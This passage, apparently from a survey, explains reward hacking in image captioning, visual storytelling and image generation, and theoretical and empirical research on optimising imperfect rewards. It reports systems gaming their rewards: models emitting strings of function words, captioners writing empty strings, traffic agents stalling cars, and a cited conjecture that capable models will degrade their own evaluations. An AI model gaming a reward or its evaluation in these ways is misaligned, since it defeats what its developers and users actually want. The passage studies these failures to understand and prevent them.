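The fraction depends mostly on recall, so words that match nothing lower it only slightly. If recall is 0.5, halving precision from 1 to 0.5 lowers the fraction only from 0.54 to 0.50. The bracket penalises broken word order, but because the exponent is small, the penalty varies little with how broken the order is. A text whose matches come in runs of four keeps 55 per cent of its score, and one whose matched words are all isolated keeps 40 per cent. Function words get less credit than content words, but almost every reference contains several of them, so "the" and "to" are much safer guesses than "school" or "quarrel" for a model that cannot predict which story a worker wrote.

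ROUGE-L is easier to exploit because it gives function words full weight. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even with other words between them, and calculates precision and recall from its length. Lin, who introduced the metric in *ROUGE*, considered it an advantage that matches need not be adjacent. He also recognised that the metric gives scattered words as much credit as an intact phrase, and offered a variant, ROUGE-W, that favours consecutive matches. Wang and colleagues' ROUGE-trained model repeated "we the was a . and to the" five times.

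An invented reference sentence, "The dog ran to the edge of the water", shows the effect on both metrics. The calculation counts only exact matches and, for ROUGE-L, weights precision and recall equally.

| Candidate | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The puppy chased the waves" | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 |
| "The to the of the" | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0 |

The string of function words scores zero on BLEU-4 because it shares no sequence of three or four words with the reference. It would score very low on CIDEr, which gives common words little weight. Both scores collapsed for the ROUGE-trained model while BLEU-1 stayed at 58.1 because most of the model's words were in the references but no longer formed phrases.

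### Near-zero rewards from BLEU and CIDEr

The sensible sentence about the puppy also scores zero on BLEU-4. BLEU multiplies together its precisions for different sequence lengths, so a zero at one length makes the whole score zero. Wang and colleagues found that many of their test stories scored close to zero on BLEU-3, though many of these were coherent and relevant. One began "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." The writer of the human reference praised the chicken, the greens and a colourful display of fruit. The machine's story is dull and repetitive, but it suits the photographs. It scored zero because it shared no three-word sequence with the reference.

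Many test stories also scored close to zero on CIDEr, because it rewards matching what the reference texts have in common, and five workers may write unrelated stories about the same photographs. Self-critical training had raised CIDEr scores on MS COCO, where people describe a picture in similar terms, but training on CIDEr for storytelling lowered the CIDEr score from 8.7 to 8.1.

Reinforcement learning depends on differences between scores. If every story the model samples for a set of photographs scores about zero, none scores much above the average, and the update has almost nothing to reinforce. The model trained on CIDEr ended up with a lower CIDEr score, so it did not game its reward. Training on BLEU changed BLEU-4 by only 0.2 points. Under both rewards, many decent stories scored about the same as bad ones.

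### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues replaced the metrics with a second neural network that learned to score stories. This network, $R_\phi$, takes a sentence and its photograph and produces a number within fixed limits. Their method, adversarial reward learning (AREL), starts from the imitation-trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and alternates between two kinds of update.

1. Adjust the reward network to score human stories higher and the policy's own stories lower. Its parameters $\phi$ move in the direction
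$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim\text{human}}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(W)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{W\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(W)\right].$$
2. Sample a story $W$ from the policy and move the policy's parameters in the direction
$$\left(R_\phi(W)-\log\pi_\theta(W)-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(W),$$
where $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise.

The term $-\log\pi_\theta(W)$ is larger for stories the policy rarely writes, so it discourages the policy from always writing the same story. With a fixed reward network, the best policy would write each story with probability proportional to $\exp(R_\phi(W))$. This matches the closed form for the KL penalty when the coefficient is 1 and the starting model assigns every story the same probability.

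A fixed metric gives an exploit the same high score throughout training. In AREL, the policy's latest stories become negative examples for the reward network. If the policy started to write "to be the" everywhere, the next updates should lower the score for that phrase. The reward still measures only how closely a story resembles those written by crowd workers, who were paid 25 or 30 cents per task.

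AREL raised METEOR only from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4, but human raters saw a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues took 150 test stories and had five workers compare each pair of models on relevance, expressiveness and concreteness. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured AREL and the percentage that favoured its rival; the rest were ties. Like AREL, the GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator against a network that learns to recognise human work, but it uses a different update rule.

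| AREL against | Relevance | Expressiveness | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.7 to 25.1 | 66.1 to 18.8 | 63.9 to 20.3 |
| Trained on BLEU | 55.8 to 27.9 | 59.1 to 26.4 | 60.1 to 26.3 |
| Trained on CIDEr | 56.1 to 28.2 | 59.1 to 26.6 | 59.5 to 24.6 |
| GAN | 52.9 to 35.8 | 48.5 to 32.2 | 49.8 to 35.8 |

In a separate test, workers saw a machine's story beside a human one and had to pick the human's. With AREL's stories, they chose correctly 54.2 per cent of the time, chose wrongly 38.4 per cent of the time, and were otherwise unsure. Wang and colleagues concluded that AREL had fooled nearly half the workers, but that figure counts the unsure ones as fooled. Workers mistook the GAN's stories for human ones 34.3 per cent of the time and the imitation-trained model's 22.4 per cent of the time. Most of AREL's gain over imitation training therefore came from learning a reward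 from human stories, and its particular formula added a little more.

The CIDEr-trained model did worst in this test, at 13.8 per cent. But it lost to AREL by smaller margins than the imitation-trained model did in the direct comparisons, so it isn't clear that training on CIDEr made the stories worse. Wang and colleagues left the METEOR- and ROUGE-trained models out of both studies. "The and it were to be the" is obviously nonsense, but without ratings from earlier in training, it isn't possible to tell when the stories began to deteriorate.

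The ratings also provide little evidence about creativity. Wang and colleagues defined expressiveness mainly as coherence, correct language and lack of repetition, and the survey question was "Which story is more coherent?" They acknowledged that AREL's stories could lack emotion and imagination. In one example, workers easily identified AREL's story as machine-written. The human writer had nicknamed the musicians "very loud band", and AREL's story had nothing comparable. The trained models also exaggerated patterns in the data. Men outnumbered women by about 2 to 1 in the training stories and by 3.4 to 1 in the generated ones, and parties became even more common relative to graduations.

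### A hand-written reward that raters preferred

AREL's success did not mean that a reward for stories had to be learned from demonstrations. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, wrote a reward with three equally weighted terms and called the resulting system ReCo-RL:

- Relevance counts words and word pairs that match the references, with extra weight for the objects and people that the human writers mentioned.
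- Coherence is the probability, according to a language model, that each sentence follows the one before. They trained this component on real pairs of sentences and on random pairs from different albums.
- Expressiveness is 1 minus the BLEU score between a sentence and the earlier sentences in the same story, so repeating a phrase lowers the reward.

Hu and colleagues kept training ReCo-RL on human stories during the reinforcement learning. Workers then compared stories for 500 photo sequences, with three workers judging each pair. They preferred ReCo-RL to AREL on relevance by 62.2 per cent to 27.6, and also preferred it on coherence and expressiveness. The two systems used different networks, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. Hu and colleagues also trained two other versions of their own network, one by imitation alone and one with BLEU as the reward. On relevance,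 workers preferred ReCo-RL to the imitation version by 64.1 per cent to 27.0 and to the BLEU version by 74.5 to 17.6.

METEOR ranked these three versions in the wrong order. The BLEU-trained version scored highest, at 35.2, although it lost to ReCo-RL by the widest margin. The imitation version scored 34.8 and ReCo-RL 33.9.

The result supports hand-written rewards designed for the task, but the test favoured this reward because the workers judged the same three qualities that the designers had written into the formula. The expressiveness term only penalises repetition, so a nonsensical sentence that repeats nothing would receive the full score for it. The other two terms and the imitation training have to prevent such sentences, and the trained model still wrote "we all had a lot of people there".

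*BERT-hLSTMs* (Su, Dai and colleagues, 2020) says that much of the reinforcement-learning work on visual stories went into finding clever reward functions, because many different stories can be good. *RoViST* (Wang, Han and Poon, 2022) proposed separate scores for grounding in the pictures, coherence and lack of redundancy, since a single number does not identify what is wrong with a story. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) still included AREL and ReCo-RL among its baselines.

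### Captions trained on stored human ratings

Developers often collect human ratings of captions to compare captioning models, and keep only each model's average. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) used the ratings of individual captions as rewards. Their training set had about 130,000 captions written by earlier models. For each caption, ten people had answered yes or no to "Is this a good caption for the image?", and the average of their answers gave a rating between 0 and 1.

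Reinforcement learning normally needs a score for each caption the model writes, but most possible captions had no rating. Sharma and colleagues therefore first trained a network to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward. The predictions had a rank correlation of roughly 0.5 with the human scores on captions from the rating dataset, but using them as the reward brought no measurable improvement. When the reward had a very large weight relative to imitation, the captioner wrote the same thing for every photograph, such as an empty string or a single full stop, and the network predicted a rating above 0.9 for it. The earlier models had not produced captions like these, so the network had no ratings from which to learn that they were bad. The network also stayed fixed while the captioner changed, unlike AREL's reward network.

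Their second method used only captions that people had actually rated. Training takes a stored caption $c$ for an image $I$ and changes the captioner's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{p_\theta(c\mid I)}{q(c\mid I)}\left(r(c\mid I)-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid I).$$

Here $r$ is the human rating and $b$ is the average rating in the dataset. If the average were 0.6, training would make a caption rated 0.9 more likely and one rated 0.2 less likely. The fraction corrects for drawing captions from a stored set instead of from the current captioner. In it, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the current captioner would write the caption, and $q$ is the probability of drawing it from the stored set. Captions without ratings contribute nothing, so an empty string can't get a high reward. The researchers also continued imitation training on 3.3 million captioned web images to prevent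 overfitting to the smaller set of ratings.

Six new raters judged each caption for 1,000 images that were in neither training set. The share of favourable ratings was 66.2 per cent for the imitation-trained captioner and 68.4 per cent for the new one, each with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Professional raters also compared the two captioners' captions side by side on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.5 meant slightly better. The new captioner gained 0.07 for informativeness, 0.06 for correctness and 0.02 for fluency. These gains were small but statistically reliable, and they came from ratings in which people judged only whether a caption was good.

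Low ratings seem to have been essential. When Sharma and colleagues only added the well-rated captions to the imitation data, the share of favourable ratings barely moved, and more than half the captions stayed identical to the original model's. When they included low ratings, fewer than 16 per cent stayed identical. The model often dropped unsupported details, such as the word "half" in "half marathon" for a picture of runners. The method is kept safe by applying the reward only to captions that earlier models had written, so it gives no direct credit for a better caption that none of them had produced.

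## 2020 to 2022: theories of what happens when an imperfect reward is optimised

People found the faults in caption and story rewards one at a time, usually by reading the outputs. Between 2020 and 2022, four research groups asked more generally when optimising an imperfect reward makes things worse. Two groups proved theorems, one trained agents in simulators, and one ran a large experiment on text. None worked with images, so how far their results apply to captioners and image generators depends on the assumptions behind each result.

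### Qualities missing from the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who values $L$ attributes of the world and a machine whose proxy reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

Their example is a recommendation feed. The person's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the designers include only the first two in the proxy. If, to use invented numbers, each proxy attribute starts at 3 and each of the others at 6.4, utility starts at 18.8. As the machine moves resources towards the proxy attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the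 proxy attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the machine can cut it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss is unlimited. For any level of utility, optimising any incomplete proxy ends below that level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns.

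Captions fit some of these assumptions. In a ten-word caption, a word used to name the bench can't be used to describe the leap. But the missing qualities have a lower limit, which limits the damage, as the floor of zero did in the feed. The theorems also assume that the machine maximises the proxy, while developers usually stop much earlier. Stopping early can leave people better off, as it did in the feed up to a total of 20, and raters did prefer captions from models trained on SPIDEr to those from models trained by imitation.

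Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The first is to hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The machine would then have to leave unchanged a long list of qualities that nobody has written down, and the KL penalty is only a crude attempt at this. The second is to keep rewriting the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most. They prove that this yields steady improvement if the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing, but the person has to know which attributes those are at each stage.

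Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result through economics. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort to the ones an employer can measure. Wang and Huang treat a trained model as such a worker, which divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities as if quality $i$ had the weight

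$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the designers value quality $i$, and $r_i$ is its weight in the reward. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward, rather than the designers' aims, drives the model's behaviour. Suppose that relevance and originality matter equally, that the reward covers only relevance (with $r_i = w_i$), and that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division of effort is an equal split. With $\lambda = 0.5$, originality gets 20 per cent of the effort, and with $\lambda = 0.9$ it gets 1 per cent.

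Wang and Huang prove that a quality outside the reward never gets more effort than it should, and usually gets less. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", which is a stronger claim than they prove. They measure hacking against the best possible division of effort, not against the model before training, so a model that improved on every quality could still count as hacking. They report no experiments.

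Their equations do not support their further claim that a reward model that outputs a single number covers only one dimension of quality. If the number rises with every quality in the proportions that the designers value, then $r_i$ equals $w_i$ throughout and the distortion disappears, though such a score is hard to build. For models that use tools, they show that the number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so an evaluation budget that grows more slowly will cover a shrinking share of them. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable models will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

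### Larger agents and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how far trained agents exploit faulty rewards. They used four simulators, covering road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards and compared each with a true reward, which they also wrote. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

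In one traffic simulation, an agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed instead. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but made the average commute much longer, because the cars on the ramp were stuck there. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and it would have been hard to predict from the true reward of the smaller networks.

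Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, four of them through a phase transition. This happened with one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, and with four of the five that measured a different quantity or measured the right one in too small an area. Nine hand-picked cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that when a designer combines several scorers, the choice of scorers matters more than their exact weights.

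One of the harmless proxies rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the game score rose too. The insulin case counts as harmful partly because Pan and colleagues chose the expected cost to a patient with little money as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the health risk that the proxy measured, which a doctor might well have called a success, but they also used more insulin, which raised the cost.

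Most of the harmful proxies had a clear positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once near the start of training and once at the agent's highest proxy reward. It was lower for the trained agents but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed correlated negatively with the true reward.

They also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward, by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing scores 50. Such detectors look for unusual behaviour, and a better agent may also behave unusually.

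### Proxies that cannot be hacked

If a good correlation is not enough, one can ask for a guarantee. Joar Skalse and three colleagues looked for one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true objective. The two are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

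$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, raising one reward can never lower the other, and the two are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter.

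The condition becomes much stricter when policies can choose at random, as captioners do when they sample words. Consider an invented photograph with three possible captions:

| | Bad caption | Plain caption | Vivid caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The proxy ranks the captions correctly. A policy that always writes the plain caption has an expected proxy reward of 5 and a true quality of 8. A policy that writes the vivid caption 60 per cent of the time and the bad one 40 per cent of the time scores 6 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true quality, so the proxy is hackable. To rule this out, the proxy would have to match the relative sizes of the gaps between captions as well as their order.

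The main theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* generalises this. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that a policy's probabilities can change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open regions.

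For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is usually a proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem. The original version included sets of just two policies, where a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them in reverse or rank them as equal. The corrected version requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line.

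*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) goes further in this direction by considering only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. It proves that the proxy and the true reward are not hackable over that pair. This result is useful for a developer who will deploy one of the two, but it does not cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

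The theorem also has limited reach because, as Skalse and colleagues say, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite ways, however unlikely training is to find them. It is also symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which seldom matter. Their example is a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, which it is unlikely to learn to do by washing dishes. They suggest that future definitions take account of how likely training is to reach each policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' condition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a looser definition, in which a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy takes the true reward below a threshold.

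### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures how much optimisation it takes before the true score falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They defined its score as the true quality of an answer to a text prompt. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels to serve as proxies.

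They optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score $R$ then followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

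The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then also fit the results of an experiment with 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

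Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave higher true scores and a weaker decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results, but their agents learned from scratch in simulators, whereas these policies were already competent language models, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

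These results concern learned rewards for text, with a larger learned reward treated as the ground truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that this setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their coefficients also give no information about CIDEr or any other hand-written score.

Later papers have nevertheless kept this approach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's choices in place of the true score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a new law from information theory and report that it explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments. They also use a model as the standard of truth, one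 with 70 billion parameters.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new labels during training. If developers do this at $k$ evenly spaced stages, the formula predicts that the true score will be $\beta d\log k$ higher. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances covered in each stage sum to $d$. AREL used the same idea by repeatedly updating its reward network on the policy's latest stories.

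### The best of a thousand outputs

Best-of-n sampling also offers a simple way to see why a true score can rise and then fall. Suppose that each output's true quality comes from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes an independent error with the same distribution, and the proxy is the sum of the two. An output with a proxy score of $p$ then has an expected true quality of

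$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid p] = p\,\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(error)}} = \frac{p}{2}.$$

The best of 16 outputs, as ranked by proxy score, has an average proxy score of 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Half of the gain in proxy score is error, but choosing from more outputs always raises the average true quality.

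In this case, one output in 1,000 is an exploit. It gets an ordinary output's proxy score plus a bonus of 10, but its true quality is −3. The table shows averages for the output that best-of-n sampling keeps.

| Outputs sampled | Chance of at least one exploit | Proxy score | True quality | True quality if there were no exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.5 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
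| 200 | 18% | 5.0 | 1.05 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | −1.05 | 2.29 |

If the sample contains an exploit, the exploit is almost always chosen. With 1,000 outputs, there is a 37 per cent chance of having no exploit, in which case the expected quality is 2.29, and a 63 per cent chance of ending up with an exploit, whose quality is −3. The overall expected quality is −1.05, which is worse than choosing an output at random.

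The exploits barely change the correlation between proxy and true quality, which is 0.71 without them and 0.67 with them, because a correlation is an average over all outputs and only 1 in 1,000 is an exploit. Best-of-n sampling, however, keeps only the output with the highest proxy score, and the top thousandth of proxy scores consists almost entirely of exploits. A researcher who checked the proxy against human ratings of 100 random outputs would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no exploit.

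Gao, Schulman and Hilton make a similar distinction. Independent, normally distributed errors would reduce the gain in true score but never reverse it, so the decline in their experiments must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to outputs that differ too much from the reward model's training examples.

### Reward errors in training

In reinforcement learning, an output affects training only as often as the policy produces it, so training does not search for rare outputs as best-of-n sampling does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect, and call such errors benign. The guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. With rewards between −1 and 1 and some simplifying choices of scale, the affected outputs must have an initial probability below about 5 in a million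 for their formula to guarantee that the policy is within 10 per cent of the ideal one after one unit of training time. For two units, the limit is about 2 in 10 billion.

The proof therefore gives no assurance about an exploit that starts out in one in 1,000 outputs. In GRPO with 16 outputs per prompt, roughly one group in 63 would contain such an exploit. With the scores from the example above, its advantage would be more than 3, which would strongly reinforce it. Once the reward had enough weight, Sharma and colleagues' captioner learned to write empty strings, which no earlier captioner had written.

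Shang and colleagues also show that a wrong reward can help a policy learn. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 30 per cent, and everything else has −1. In their simplified setting, the push on each output is its probability times its advantage. At first this is 0.37 for the mediocre output and 0.014 for the best one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output gets a positive push. For a captioner, this would mean scoring the safe, dull caption too low so that the policy can learn a better one. The error speeds up learning only if the policy already produces the better caption sometimes.

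Shang and colleagues tested a related prediction by training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one instruction started out much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one with the half-point reward, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. The theory behind the prediction assumes a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, and they found exceptions in practice.

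They also trained each of four language models with 13 different reward models. The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks two outputs correctly, and their theory suggests ignoring some of the reward model's mistakes. This usually better predicted how much a language model would improve, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The quality of a reward depends on which policy trains on it, so testing the reward alone can miss a great deal.

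Small errors in a reward can do serious harm in tasks with many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a slight reward for reaching an intermediate goal. In its main example, the agent gets a large reward for going on to the final goal, but then must go a long time without any. It therefore gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever. There is less room for this when a caption receives one score at the end, though something similar happened with SPICE, which did not penalise captioners for repeating "with a bus".

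*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that designers know roughly how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. Its method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function consistent with that correlation. In several test environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that optimises a single fixed proxy. Improving the worst case can lower the average, and the method needs the correlation as an input. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a correlation of 0.67 would be consistent with the highest-scoring outputs being either exploits or unusually good work, so a policy that guards against exploits has to give up some of the good work.

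## 2021 to 2024: similarity and beauty scores as rewards for generated images

Image generators have no equivalent of the reference texts behind CIDEr and METEOR, because a prompt such as "a rabbit is wearing a space suit" has no reference picture to compare against. From 2021, researchers could use the CLIP network to compare a picture directly with a text. They soon combined it with a second scorer that predicts how beautiful people will find a picture, so designers could include both relevance and beauty in a formula.

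### CLIPScore

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. One of its networks turns a picture into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version described here, and another does the same for a text. Training made the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions, and pushed mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, scored captions by the cosine of the angle between the caption's vector $c$ and the picture's vector $v$:

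$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,v)=2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),0).$$

The cosines generally fell between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1.

CLIPScore uses no reference captions, but its scores matched human ratings more closely than those of metrics that use them. On 17,000 expert ratings of how accurately captions described photographs, its rank correlation with the raters was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr. To check that CLIP had not memorised the test pictures, Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. For each photograph, three of the researchers chose the more accurate of two machine captions. CLIPScore matched the majority choice 86 per cent of the time, while always picking the shorter caption matched it 72 per cent of the time.

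These tests were about accuracy, and CLIPScore was worse at judging other qualities. In one dataset, people had written captions in a given mood, such as dramatic or sympathetic. Raters found these more engaging than plain descriptions 65 per cent of the time, but CLIPScore gave the plain description the higher score 80 per cent of the time. When both captions were meant to be engaging, CLIPScore matched the raters' choice 57 per cent of the time, no better than a rule based on length. On news captions it scored 65 per cent and METEOR scored 93 per cent, partly because a news photograph, such as one of a dining room, does not show why the newspaper printed it. Hessel and colleagues suggested trying CLIPScore as a reward for captioning models, but only for literal descriptions.

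Similarity scores can misjudge even literal descriptions. When a false caption differed from the true one by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore gave the true caption a higher score 87 per cent of the time. But *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) found that CLIPScore and two similar metrics did poorly on pairs of captions that shared most of their words but had very different meanings, even though all three metrics correlate highly with human judgement.

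### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, released a beauty predictor that runs on top of CLIP. It multiplies each number in a picture's CLIP vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The predictor does not use the prompt, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a dog.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes the predictor's training data as 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, with artwork making up most of the top-rated images. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) instead names the Aesthetic Visual Analysis dataset as the source. These descriptions may cover different parts or versions of the data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, found that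 the ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

The predictor's scores are a poor guide to professional annotators' judgement. On a benchmark of realistic images, *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) measured a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the predictor's scores and the ratings of calibrated professionals. The predictor scored anime and casual snapshots disproportionately high. The report was presenting a rival predictor and used its own benchmark, so an independent test might find a higher correlation, but one this low leaves most of the variation in the professionals' ratings unexplained.

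The predictor influenced image generators even before anyone used it as a reward. Developers used it to choose about 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B, and they trained models like Stable Diffusion on such filtered sets. The audit found that the filter was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women, and more likely to drop images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. A KL penalty can't correct this bias, because it keeps the model close to a starting model that learned from images the predictor had selected.

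### A formula for relevance plus beauty

Hao and colleagues combined the two scorers into one hand-written reward. They left the image generator, Stable Diffusion, unchanged and trained a small language model to rewrite users' prompts. They first trained it to imitate prompts that experienced users had engineered, which often end in a string of style words. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the resulting pictures.

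Let $x$ be the user's prompt, $y$ the rewritten prompt, and $i_x$ and $i_y$ pictures generated from each. With $g_{\text{CLIP}}$ for CLIP similarity and $g_{\text{aes}}$ for the aesthetic predictor, the two terms are

$$f_{\text{rel}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(20\,g_{\text{CLIP}}(x,i_y)-5.6,\;0\right)\right],\qquad f_{\text{aes}}=\mathbb{E}\left[g_{\text{aes}}(i_y)-g_{\text{aes}}(i_x)\right].$$

The relevance term compares the new picture with the original prompt, so a rewrite that changes the subject should lose points. The term is 20 times the CLIP similarity minus 5.6, capped at zero, so each hundredth of similarity below 0.28 lowers the score by 0.2 points. Hao and colleagues chose these numbers to suit the usual range of CLIP scores, and wanted training to focus on beauty once a picture was relevant enough. The cap also removes any incentive to generate pictures with abnormally high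 CLIP scores, but the beauty term has no such cap.

The full reward subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y)=f_{\text{aes}}+f_{\text{rel}}-\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

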